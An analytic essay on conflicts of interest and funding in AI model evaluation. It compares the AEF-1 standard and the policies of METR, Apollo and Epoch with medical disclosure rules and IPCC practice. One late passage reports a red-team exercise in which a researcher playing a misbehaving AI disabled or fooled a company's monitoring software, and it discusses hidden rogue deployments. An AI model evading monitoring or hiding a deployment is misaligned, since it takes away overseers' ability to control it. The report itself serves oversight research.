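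Nested Knowledge's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy*, for example, requires staff to report a listed company if their payments and shares from it total more than $5,000 over 12 months. They must report a private company if it pays them more than $5,000 or if they hold shares in it of any value. Someone with a $4,000 consulting fee and $2,000 of shares would have to report a listed company because the total is $6,000, and a private one because of the shares alone. The stricter rule for private shares makes sense, since nobody can look up their price and they may later be worth far more.

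All these rules depend on researchers being honest. Readers can check a doctor's disclosures against the US government's public Open Payments database, where drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals.

Trial registration deals with a different problem, the freedom to choose a result after seeing the data. Since 2005, the ICMJE's journals have required researchers to enter a trial's plan, including its main outcome, in a public registry before the first patient joins. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better on any one outcome, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one of them favours the drug is

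1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

Researchers who can pick their main outcome afterwards could report success in more than a fifth of such trials, compared with 2.5% if they have to name it beforehand.

Panels that write treatment guidelines have stricter rules, because many doctors follow their advice. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that members with conflicts make up only a minority of a panel, and that the chair have none. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a company as relevant even if the company only makes a competing product. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

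### Do medicine's rules work?

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later. Trial registration was strongly associated with this change.

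The main funder was a government institute, and trials co-sponsored by a company were no more likely than the others to report a benefit. If registration explains the drop, it removed a bias that public funding had failed to prevent. But other things also changed between the two periods the study compares. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, for example, so later treatments had less room to show a benefit. Oostrom found that the sponsor effect in psychiatric drug trials shrank after 2005. Like Kaplan and Irvin's result, this is consistent with registration reducing bias, but it also comes from comparing two periods.

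The evidence on disclosure is less encouraging. Don Moore, who co-wrote the work on moral seduction, tested it with Daylian Cain and George Loewenstein in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance and getting advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the volunteers whose advisers gained from high estimates were told how those advisers were paid.

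| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| From accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| From high estimates, undisclosed | $20 | $17 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, adding $4 of exaggeration. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or they may have exaggerated to make up for the distrust they expected. The estimators discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the extra $3 didn't offset the added exaggeration, so their estimates were higher than those of people who didn't know about the conflict.

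The coin experiment is a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough by itself, even though an AI evaluator has more to lose from exaggerating than a volunteer does, and some readers of an evaluation are experts who can check parts of it. Estimators knew the advice was biased but couldn't tell by how much, and readers of a risk assessment are usually in the same position.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR contributed to the standard and has since used it in its Frontier Risk Report. Transluce has used it in an evaluation of how AI models handle mental health.

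The organisations that follow AEF-1 helped to write it. Medical journal editors set the disclosure rules for authors and can reject a paper from anyone who breaks them. The Forum has no such power over evaluators or companies. In its open letter of September 2026, it called for conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for ignoring what other fields have learned. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the ICMJE's policy takes about one. By his count, nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to the members' own work. He then goes through its clauses, looking for conflicts of interest they would miss.

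The first clause concerns jobs. Evaluators must state whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last week could truthfully answer no, and so could someone who will join it next week. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of the people who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous work.
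- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, and METR credits him in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his former job.
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o.

The job talks are the most serious of these, because a person hoping for an offer has a reason to please the company they are evaluating. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. His comparison with medicine is weaker here than elsewhere, because the *PNAS* rule he quotes covers past interests and so applies more easily to a former job than to a possible future one. US federal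 law is a better model, since it generally bars officials, including those who review new drugs, from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job.

Medicine's look-back periods would have covered Cunningham's move. The source Bak-Coleman gives for it dates from September 2025, about five months before METR began the assessment. The length of the period could matter for Hewitt. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, so a 48-month rule would cover his work on it until 2028, while a 12-month rule might not. Neither example shows that a past job changed a finding. A former employee may feel loyal to the company or may have left over disagreements with it, so the direction of any bias is also unclear.

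### Competitors, relatives and donors

AEF-1 also bars the company whose system is under test from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The rule does not cover the company's rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025.

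Bak-Coleman writes that if Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A shareholder that competes with OpenAI could gain from a harsh report, while Goodfire's wish to keep OpenAI's cooperation would give it a reason to be lenient. The two pressures might partly cancel out, but readers can't tell whether they do.

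In its September letter, published more than two months before this criticism, the Forum went further than AEF-1. It asked that embedded evaluators "not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies", without limiting this to the company being assessed. That would rule out control by a competitor, but probably not a small investment. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding shares doesn't cover Goodfire's case either, because there an AI company owns part of the evaluator.

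AEF-1's rules on family ties cover shares that a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example in which a brother and sister found an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

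The US health research policies above wouldn't cover the sister's shares either, because they extend only to spouses, partners and dependent children. Auditing rules can be broader. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that under such a standard METR, whose staff have close friends at AI companies, would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. If AI evaluators applied that standard strictly, they might lose many of the few people who can do the work.

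Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of future access, and that it lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. Medical journals ask authors to name their funders and explain the funders' role, but they don't generally ask authors to disclose the funders' investments. This gap matters more in AI evaluation because some of the main donors were early investors in the companies being evaluated.

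AEF-1 has a general clause requiring evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. An honest evaluator could read it as covering a job offer, a sister's shares or a father's donation. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a broad duty works without specific questions. Moore and colleagues' work on moral seduction gives a reason to prefer specific questions, since people often fail to notice how their own interests affect them. Evaluators can , for example, say whether they had job talks in the past year without having to judge whether those talks created a relevant conflict.

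After Bak-Coleman's first article in November, people involved with the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, which became the subject of his second. That article appeared on 3 December 2026, and neither the Forum nor METR seems to have replied publicly in the two days since. Bak-Coleman describes the evaluations as clearly captured. His examples show that AEF-1 lets important ties go unreported, but they don't establish capture, because he doesn't compare the findings of evaluators with and without those ties.

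### The evaluators' own policies

Evaluators can also set their own rules. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Its policy includes a test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, in which staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and what the person involved contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would trust the assessment materially less.

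This test is broad enough to cover friendships, past jobs and talks about new ones. But METR's own staff have to imagine how the outsider would react, and they may overestimate their colleagues' objectivity. METR could reduce this problem by showing the written details to a few people outside the organisation and asking for their reactions.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four firmer rules. Apollo refuses:

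- payment that depends on the outcome of its work
- grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate
- work that would misrepresent its research or results

Apollo also recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. For those people, the rule is stricter than the heart associations' rule, which lets a conflicted panel member join the discussion. But Apollo's rule is narrower in that it doesn't mention financial interests in a competitor.

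Epoch AI's commitments on disclosure and editorial independence cover its contracts but not its staff's shares or job plans. Epoch AI can also leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off its public list, a threshold six times the $5,000 one for individual researchers in medicine. An organisation can reasonably use a higher threshold than a person, but a $25,000 client might still matter to a small evaluator.

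Donors have conflict rules too. When a grant investigator at Coefficient Giving discloses a conflict, the legal team can recommend telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. The choice depends partly on whether there is a suitable replacement. AI evaluators also have trouble finding replacements. The team for METR's November assessment was so small that recusing one person could have removed much of it. The heart associations' compromise might suit such cases. The conflicted person would supply analysis, and someone else would decide what the report concludes.

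### Refusing company money or charging a market rate

METR and Apollo Research disagree most clearly about fees. METR refuses company money and says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. It wants evaluation to become a well-functioning industry like older and larger ones, and believes this requires paying evaluators fairly. Apollo describes this arrangement as temporary, until the field is mature enough for other ways of paying. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture.

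METR and Apollo each accept something that the other's rules seem to exclude. Apollo charges fees that METR wouldn't take. METR accepts free tokens, which it also uses for general research and engineering, and these look much like the grants outside a contract that Apollo refuses.

An evaluator can have a financial conflict of interest without receiving cash. Suppose it gets free tokens that would cost $500,000 a year to buy, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing them from 10% to 40%. Writing that report would add 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000 a year to the evaluator's expected loss.

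Now suppose a company instead pays the evaluator a $500,000 fee for work that costs $400,000. If the evaluator loses the contract, it also saves the cost of the work, so at the same odds the expected loss is only 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000. This assumes the staff can quickly move to other projects. If they can't, and the evaluator has to keep paying them, the expected loss is closer to $150,000. The figures are invented, but by this reasoning a fee can put less pressure on an evaluator than a gift of equal value.

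Market-rate fees also avoid subsidising clients, which is why Epoch AI charges them. If a charity evaluates a rich company's models for free, the charity's donors in effect pay for some of the company's safety testing. Part of the case for METR's flat refusal of company money is that it is easier to trust, because readers can understand it at once, while they would find it harder to judge how much a fee influences an evaluator.

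### The rules compared

| Subject | Medicine | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Journals require authors to disclose them | METR refuses them; Apollo Research charges market rates; the AI Evaluator Forum opposes pay that depends on findings |
| Shares | Nested Knowledge staff report listed companies above $5,000 and any private stake | AEF-1 requires disclosure; Apollo Research recuses the person |
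| Family | ETR covers spouses, partners and dependent children | AEF-1 deals with shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant |
| Recent jobs | Look-back periods of 12 to 48 months | AEF-1's checklist asks about simultaneous work only |
| Future jobs | US law restricts officials who are negotiating a job | AEF-1 has no specific question; METR's reasonable-person test could apply |
| Donors' stakes | Journals ask who the funders are, but generally not what they own | AEF-1 lets them stay undisclosed, according to Bak-Coleman |
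| Recusal | Conflicted members of heart guideline panels can't vote | Apollo Research recuses people with a financial interest in the company |
| Advance registration | Journals require it before the first patient joins | No general requirement |
| Right to publish | The ICMJE tells authors to avoid contracts that let funders interfere | The AI Evaluator Forum accepts limited redactions; companies have sometimes had broader rights |

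Medicine's rules are clearly stronger on recent jobs, advance registration and the right to publish. The ICMJE's advice on publication applies to nonprofit sponsors as well as companies, and covers access to the data and freedom to analyse it. Some of METR's agreements have fallen well short of this. In October 2026 METR reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment, the danger that a model acts in ways its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it.

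Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. But even an unused veto can affect a report if its authors avoid criticisms they think the company would block. Readers can't detect this from a list of changes, because the authors would have made those choices before the company saw a draft.

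Registration could expose some of these choices. Before testing a model, an evaluator could record which tests it planned to run, how many attempts the model would get and what result would count as dangerous. Readers would then notice if the evaluator planned ten hacking tests but reported only the most reassuring or most alarming one. Companies would object to a public entry that revealed an unreleased model, so the evaluator could instead give a dated plan to a third party and publish it with the report. Tests that a company cancelled might then stay hidden unless the third party eventually released every plan.

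Registration fits fixed tests better than open-ended investigations. METR couldn't have listed in advance everything it would look for after the break-in at Hugging Face. Penalizing every change of plan could also discourage evaluators from following up surprising results. Medical researchers can report unplanned analyses if they label them as unplanned, and AI evaluators could do the same.

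## How does climate assessment guard against interested funders?

Governments fund the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which produces the main international assessment of climate science, and many of them have a strong interest in the findings. Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member countries include oil exporters, which could lose income if the world burns less fuel, and low-lying island states, which could lose land if it doesn't.

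### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) explains that hundreds of scientists volunteer to summarise thousands of published papers. Governments nominate experts, but the IPCC's elected scientific leaders select the authors, according to the UK government's guide *Contributing to the IPCC*. Because the IPCC doesn't pay its authors, a government that stops funding the IPCC can't cut their salaries unless it also employs them.

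Experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final one. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. Its 2021 report on the physical science received more than 78,000 comments.

Authors can still ignore valid review comments. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, found that one reviewer had pointed out a contradiction in the passage and another had supplied references with different conclusions. The authors did not change the text. The written comments did at least let the Council find out what had gone wrong.

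Governments have the most influence over the Summary for Policymakers, the part officials are most likely to read. Scientists draft it, and government delegates then negotiate the wording line by line. The scientists can reject changes that contradict the full report, but many respondents to the Council's questionnaire still worried about politically motivated edits. The Council thought that governments' different aims might cancel each other out, but this protection disappears when they all want the same thing. The Council also noted that approval sessions often end with an all-night meeting, which favours countries with large delegations.

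A Dutch government agency found that one of the 2007 summaries put more emphasis on the harm from climate change than the full report did. The participating governments had agreed to this approach. Such a summary can be one-sided in what it includes even if every sentence is accurate.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

In 2010 the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. Critics had questioned its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, for advising energy companies and sitting on their boards. Pachauri said he had given away all the money from these roles. The InterAcademy Council didn't investigate the claims, but it recommended a rigorous policy, and the IPCC adopted one in May 2011. An IPCC task group had rejected rules written for salaried staff because they could discourage volunteers.

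The IPCC's current conflict-of-interest policy, IPCC (2024), covers its leaders, the main authors, the editors who oversee the review and the professional staff who support them. All of them must disclose any current interest that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity.

The policy doesn't treat strong opinions as a conflict of interest. It calls them "bias", meaning a point of view rather than a systematic error in findings, and tells the people who choose authors to balance these views across the team. For example, an author who firmly believes in nuclear power has no conflict, while one who owns shares in a reactor company may have one. Balancing the team also gives some protection against selection by funders.

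On the disclosure form, authors list their jobs, consulting, research money, shares and patents, and who pays for their travel. They also say whether their work could harm the interests of people close to them, such as adult children or siblings. That requirement would probably cover Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator, whose sister owns shares in the AI company under assessment.

The IPCC's policy treats a pending job application as a current interest, so the member of METR's team who was discussing a job with Anthropic would probably have had to report the talks. Unlike medical journals, the IPCC has no fixed look-back period. It excludes past interests that have ended and can't reasonably affect how someone behaves now, which leaves more to the individual's judgment.

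People can resolve a conflict of interest by selling shares or by recusing themselves from particular decisions. If they can't resolve it, they cannot take part unless they are authors whose contribution is unique and whose conflict the IPCC thinks it can manage. The IPCC must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. It keeps all other disclosure forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

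Readers therefore have to trust the IPCC's internal committees. According to the IPCC, one of these committees reviewed all 45 forms from the organization's elected leadership in March 2013 and found no conflicts of interest. Some committee members had earlier worried that the forms contained too little information, so the result is only modestly reassuring.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy does not cover the government delegates who approve the summaries, although those delegates represent the IPCC's funders. It does say that people who helped write a report should avoid approving that text on a government's behalf.

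### Who pays the IPCC

From 1989 to June 2025, the United States gave CHF 53.4 million, or 30%, of the CHF 177.2 million in contributions that IPCC (2025) lists. In 2024 it gave 27% of CHF 5.3 million, and no other contributor gave more than 12%. The Herfindahl index for that year is 0.11, equivalent to 8.7 funders giving equal amounts. Including nearly CHF 1 million that Japan gave separately for work on emissions inventories would lower this only to 8.5 funders. The equivalent figure for Epoch AI's published donations is 1.1.

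When the US cut its contribution to the IPCC from CHF 2 million in 2016 to nothing in 2017, the other contributors raised their total from CHF 2.4 million to CHF 4.6 million, some of it pledged for later years. In 2025, the US had paid nothing by the end of June, and this time the other funders did not make up the difference. Contributions for the whole year came to about CHF 3.8 million, almost exactly what the other funders had given in 2024. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, the Trump administration said it intended to leave the IPCC, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal.

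The IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025, and its reserves fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million (IPCC, 2026). If it spends as planned and contributions stay at the 2025 level, the money will run out by the end of 2028, before the current set of reports is complete. The IPCC doesn't say how much of the shortfall is due to the US. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes a fall of roughly 30% in the fund partly to the loss of American money. The Pacific news service PINA reported that by mid-2026 the IPCC had received only 19% of that year's approved budget.

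Severe cuts, including holding every meeting online from 2027 and not translating the reports, would keep the IPCC solvent. Before an online session in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned the IPCC about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part (*Q&A*, 2026). Losing a large funder can therefore change who takes part in the assessment, even if the funder never asks for a different conclusion.

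The crisis at that December session was about permission to spend money, because the IPCC's secretariat can't spend any without an agreed budget. Governments had failed to agree on a budget in October because they disagreed about whether the next reports should be ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. They eventually passed a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". They put off the argument about dates until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

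The IPCC decides by consensus, so a country's power to block a decision doesn't depend on what it pays. Saudi Arabia has given CHF 16,500 since 1989, and in March 2026 it insisted on discussing the timetable. A delay could make a report miss the negotiations it was meant to inform, even if its findings stayed the same.

### Funders in climate and energy research

The IPCC's authors also depend on the studies they summarise, some of which have interested funders. In *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) looked for signs of influence in 1,706 reports from energy centres at 26 universities, including some centres that got most of their funding from the gas industry. They used a program to score the tone of nearly 1.2 million sentences based on positive and negative words. Centres funded by fossil fuel companies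 wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres that depended less on such money were more neutral about gas and favoured solar and hydroelectric power.

Funder influence would produce this pattern, but so would gas companies choosing centres that already liked gas. The study measures tone, so it doesn't show which centres were right. The sentences it analyses come from only 26 universities, so it has far less information about funding than one might assume from the number of sentences.

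The Berkeley Earth project's findings went against the apparent interests of one of its funders. The physicist Richard Muller, who had criticised earlier climate research, started the project in 2010 to re-examine the temperature record. A foundation of Charles Koch, whose family company has large oil interests, gave $150,000 of the first $623,000 (approximately) in funding. In 2011 Muller's team reported that average land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which closely matched the existing records. The following year Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause.

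Berkeley Earth shows that a funder's interest need not determine the result, though one project can't rule out a general tendency. Muller's team worked from weather station records and published its data and methods, so critics could have repeated any calculation they doubted. An energy centre has much more freedom to choose how favourably to describe natural gas. This may help explain the different results, though the two cases also differ in many other ways.

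### Two AI bodies on similar lines

Governments have created two bodies that assess AI research in a similar way. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads its team of independent experts. Countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but the writers have full discretion over the content and don't need governments to approve each line.

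This arrangement protects the text from a government veto, but it relies heavily on one government for money. The UK pays for the secretariat, which is part of its AI Security Institute. That institute also tests AI models, so it supports a report whose writers may have to judge the institute's own work. The InterAcademy Council raised this kind of problem when it suggested that the IPCC consider how far authors would be reviewing their own or their employers' research. The *International AI Safety Report* lists its contributors' affiliations, but these don't show whether contributors own shares in AI companies.

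The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

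The UN Secretariat supports the panel, so the panel depends mainly on money from member states. The United States, whose assessed share of the UN's regular budget is 22%, voted against the appointments in February 2026. If the United States, the panel's largest potential funder, refuses to support it, the panel could face the same problem as the IPCC.

### Where the comparison fails

Even a fully independent AI panel would have weaker evidence to work with than the IPCC does. Climate researchers have published a large literature, much of it based on temperature records, ice cores and satellite measurements that no company controls. AI evaluators often must produce the primary evidence themselves, on terms set by the company they are assessing.

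The IPCC's rules would do little about evidence that never reaches its authors. Suppose ten evaluations all understate a risk by a fifth because companies withheld the same kind of information. An impartial panel that averages the ten will understate the risk by the same amount, and rules about its members' shareholdings won't correct the error.

Some climate evidence also concerns companies' private operations, but researchers can use aircraft or satellites to measure a gas field's methane leaks without the operator's consent. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing a model with downloadable weights, but researchers can't do this with unreleased models.

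A panel that summarises AI research also has to work much faster than the IPCC, which finished its last full assessment in 2023 and plans to complete the next one in 2029. That schedule allows several rounds of open review, but an AI company may release several new models before reviewers finish commenting on a draft about the old ones.

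## What does concentrated funding make possible, and what does it put at risk?

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI safety in 2015, eight years before the UK set up its AI institute. A body that needs 195 governments to agree, as the IPCC does, would probably have taken much longer to start.

Alexander Berger thinks this is the right role for philanthropy. He told Smith that donors can act before governments are ready to regulate, and back causes that have a strong ethical case but neither majority support nor an obvious market. He said Redwood Research's work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in this view, but at least one government later took up the work. According to Coefficient Giving, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now study the kind of safeguards that Redwood pioneered.

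Donors can also fund work that many people use but few would pay for. Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and AI models for anyone to use, so a company that finds the data useful can wait for someone else to pay for it. Epoch AI sells some research to clients, but to sell the public data it would have to restrict access to it.

### METR's Audacious grant

METR announced $17 million from the Audacious Project on 9 October 2024, which it calls its first funding on an institutional scale. The money was part of a $38 million award to Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR would study what AI agents could do on their own, and RAND would concentrate on how people might misuse AI. In RAND's *Canary*, RAND president Jason Matheny stresses that the project assesses systems still in development.

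METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. At that rate, $17 million would last about two years. Raising that sum in gifts of $100,000 would have required 170 donors and left METR's staff less time for research.

About half of METR's spending that year went on pay. Five of its technical staff each earned roughly $215,000 to $270,000, including pay from related organisations. METR has said that it competes directly with AI companies for researchers, and that its fundraising limits its hiring because the companies' pay is rising so fast. An evaluator that couldn't pay such salaries would have to rely on people willing to earn much less than they could at an AI company.

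Large donations also make it easier to refuse company money. METR's 2024 tax filing shows no income from services and 99.7% of revenue from contributions. METR was once willing to take donations from AI company employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses gifts from any employee of a frontier company, a rule that a group short of money would find much harder to adopt.

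METR published several influential studies after the grant. In one, it found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. In another, a randomised trial, it found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. The trial's result doesn't obviously suit either an AI company or a donor worried about rapid progress, so it is some evidence that METR's funding didn't determine its findings.

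The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 described how a METR researcher working inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR also concluded that AI agents couldn't yet hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. METR said donors' support had helped it hire researchers and managers that spring. The Audacious grant was not the only funding behind these studies, since METR had other donors by then.

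The grant was large, but it didn't tie METR to a single donor, because the Audacious Project brings together many funders. Their other awards that year went to groups such as Argentine forensic anthropologists and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. METR therefore got much of the speed and scale that one big donor could offer, but from a group with much wider interests.

### When a donor fails

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a grantmaking body, the Future Fund, in February 2022 and collapsed nine months later. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit over possible* (Reynolds, 2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them.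 Others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the bankruptcy institute ABI's (2023) summary of a Reuters report.

The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. The center's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and the center later returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs. It called the decision to return the money easy because it hadn't spent most of it and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Groups that had already spent their grants faced a harder choice.

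That same month, Open Philanthropy granted the centre $1.25 million over two years, according to its *Alignment Research Center*. The amounts match, but Open Philanthropy described the grant as general support and didn't link it to FTX. Whatever the reason, the centre had lost one large donor and was relying more on another.

The collapse also ended a competition that offered up to $1.5 million to people who could change the Future Fund's views on AI. One entrant wrote in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced* that they had already spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned another five. Open Philanthropy (2022) said it would run its own contest so that this work wouldn't go to waste. Its prizes totaled $225,000, or 15% of the earlier maximum.

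Open Philanthropy could replace only part of what FTX had promised. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy said it would honour existing commitments but temporarily pause most new "longtermist" grants (those meant to improve the distant future, including its AI grants). Meta's share price had also fallen, reducing the wealth of Open Philanthropy's main donors, so both big funders had less to give in the same year.

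A second donor makes a complete loss of funding less likely but doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. A group with one donor has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. If the failures are independent, a group with two equal donors has a 1% chance of losing all its funding and an 18% chance of losing half. The expected loss is 10% of income in both cases. If both donors' money comes from technology shares, their failures won't be independent, and the second donor gives less protection.

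### When a donor changes its mind

In June 2024, Good Ventures said it would stop funding several small areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not expand into new ones for the time being. It said that working on so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision, and that it hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

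A small part of a large donor's budget can be most of the money in a small field. Commenters in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* listed the areas Good Ventures had abandoned, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could matter morally. The research group Rethink Priorities described its losses in a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, had agreed to support its insect work through 2026. The group had also raised some money for research on digital sentience, but had no long-term commitments.

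Dustin Moskovitz said in the discussion that his energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than his money. He worried that work on digital minds would lead people to think AI was dangerous only if it became conscious. He hoped another donor would fund this work and explain it to the public. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to fund it again. By then about 16 months had passed, long enough for researchers to have moved to other jobs.

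Oliver Habryka complained in the same discussion that Good Ventures was ruling out particular methods, associations and conclusions, rather than just working on fewer subjects. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, works on AI safety but could no longer get grants. Moskovitz replied that he needed broad rules because he couldn't know every grantee but still felt responsible for them all. He accepted, based on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it.

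Habryka's organisation had lost money, so he was not neutral, and nothing in the exchange shows that anyone softened a finding about AI. Open Philanthropy staff have since said that they fund hundreds of people who disagree with them on fundamental points, and that most guesses about why they turned a proposal down are wrong. But even wrong guesses can make grantees cautious, because a group that doesn't know why another group lost a grant may avoid subjects that the donor would willingly have funded.

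### What the main donor said about its limits

In Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Berger wrote that the organization had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and that this rate of spending was too slow. It had struggled to hire senior staff and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier grants. When one donor supplies most of a field's money, its staff vacancies can hold back the whole field, which would be much less of a problem with many competing funders.

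Some groups also can't easily take the main donor's money. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that there were probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Coefficient Giving said in its October 2025 appeal for more funders that conservative groups are better off with recognisably conservative donors, and that Good Ventures might not suit some of these groups.

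Coefficient Giving estimated in the appeal that new donors could typically find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would make in AI safety. This figure deserves some caution because Coefficient Giving wants to attract donors. But the reasoning is plausible, because a new donor can choose from good projects that Good Ventures has missed or can't support.

Coefficient Giving has had some success in finding other donors, who supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and gave more than twice as much in 2025. However, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the $300 million or more these donors had given by late 2025 went to global health, so AI evaluators gained much less than the total suggests.

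### The political cost

By September 2026, AI companies were looking for outsiders to check their work, and critics were attacking some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

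METR answered that it takes no money from frontier AI companies, and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

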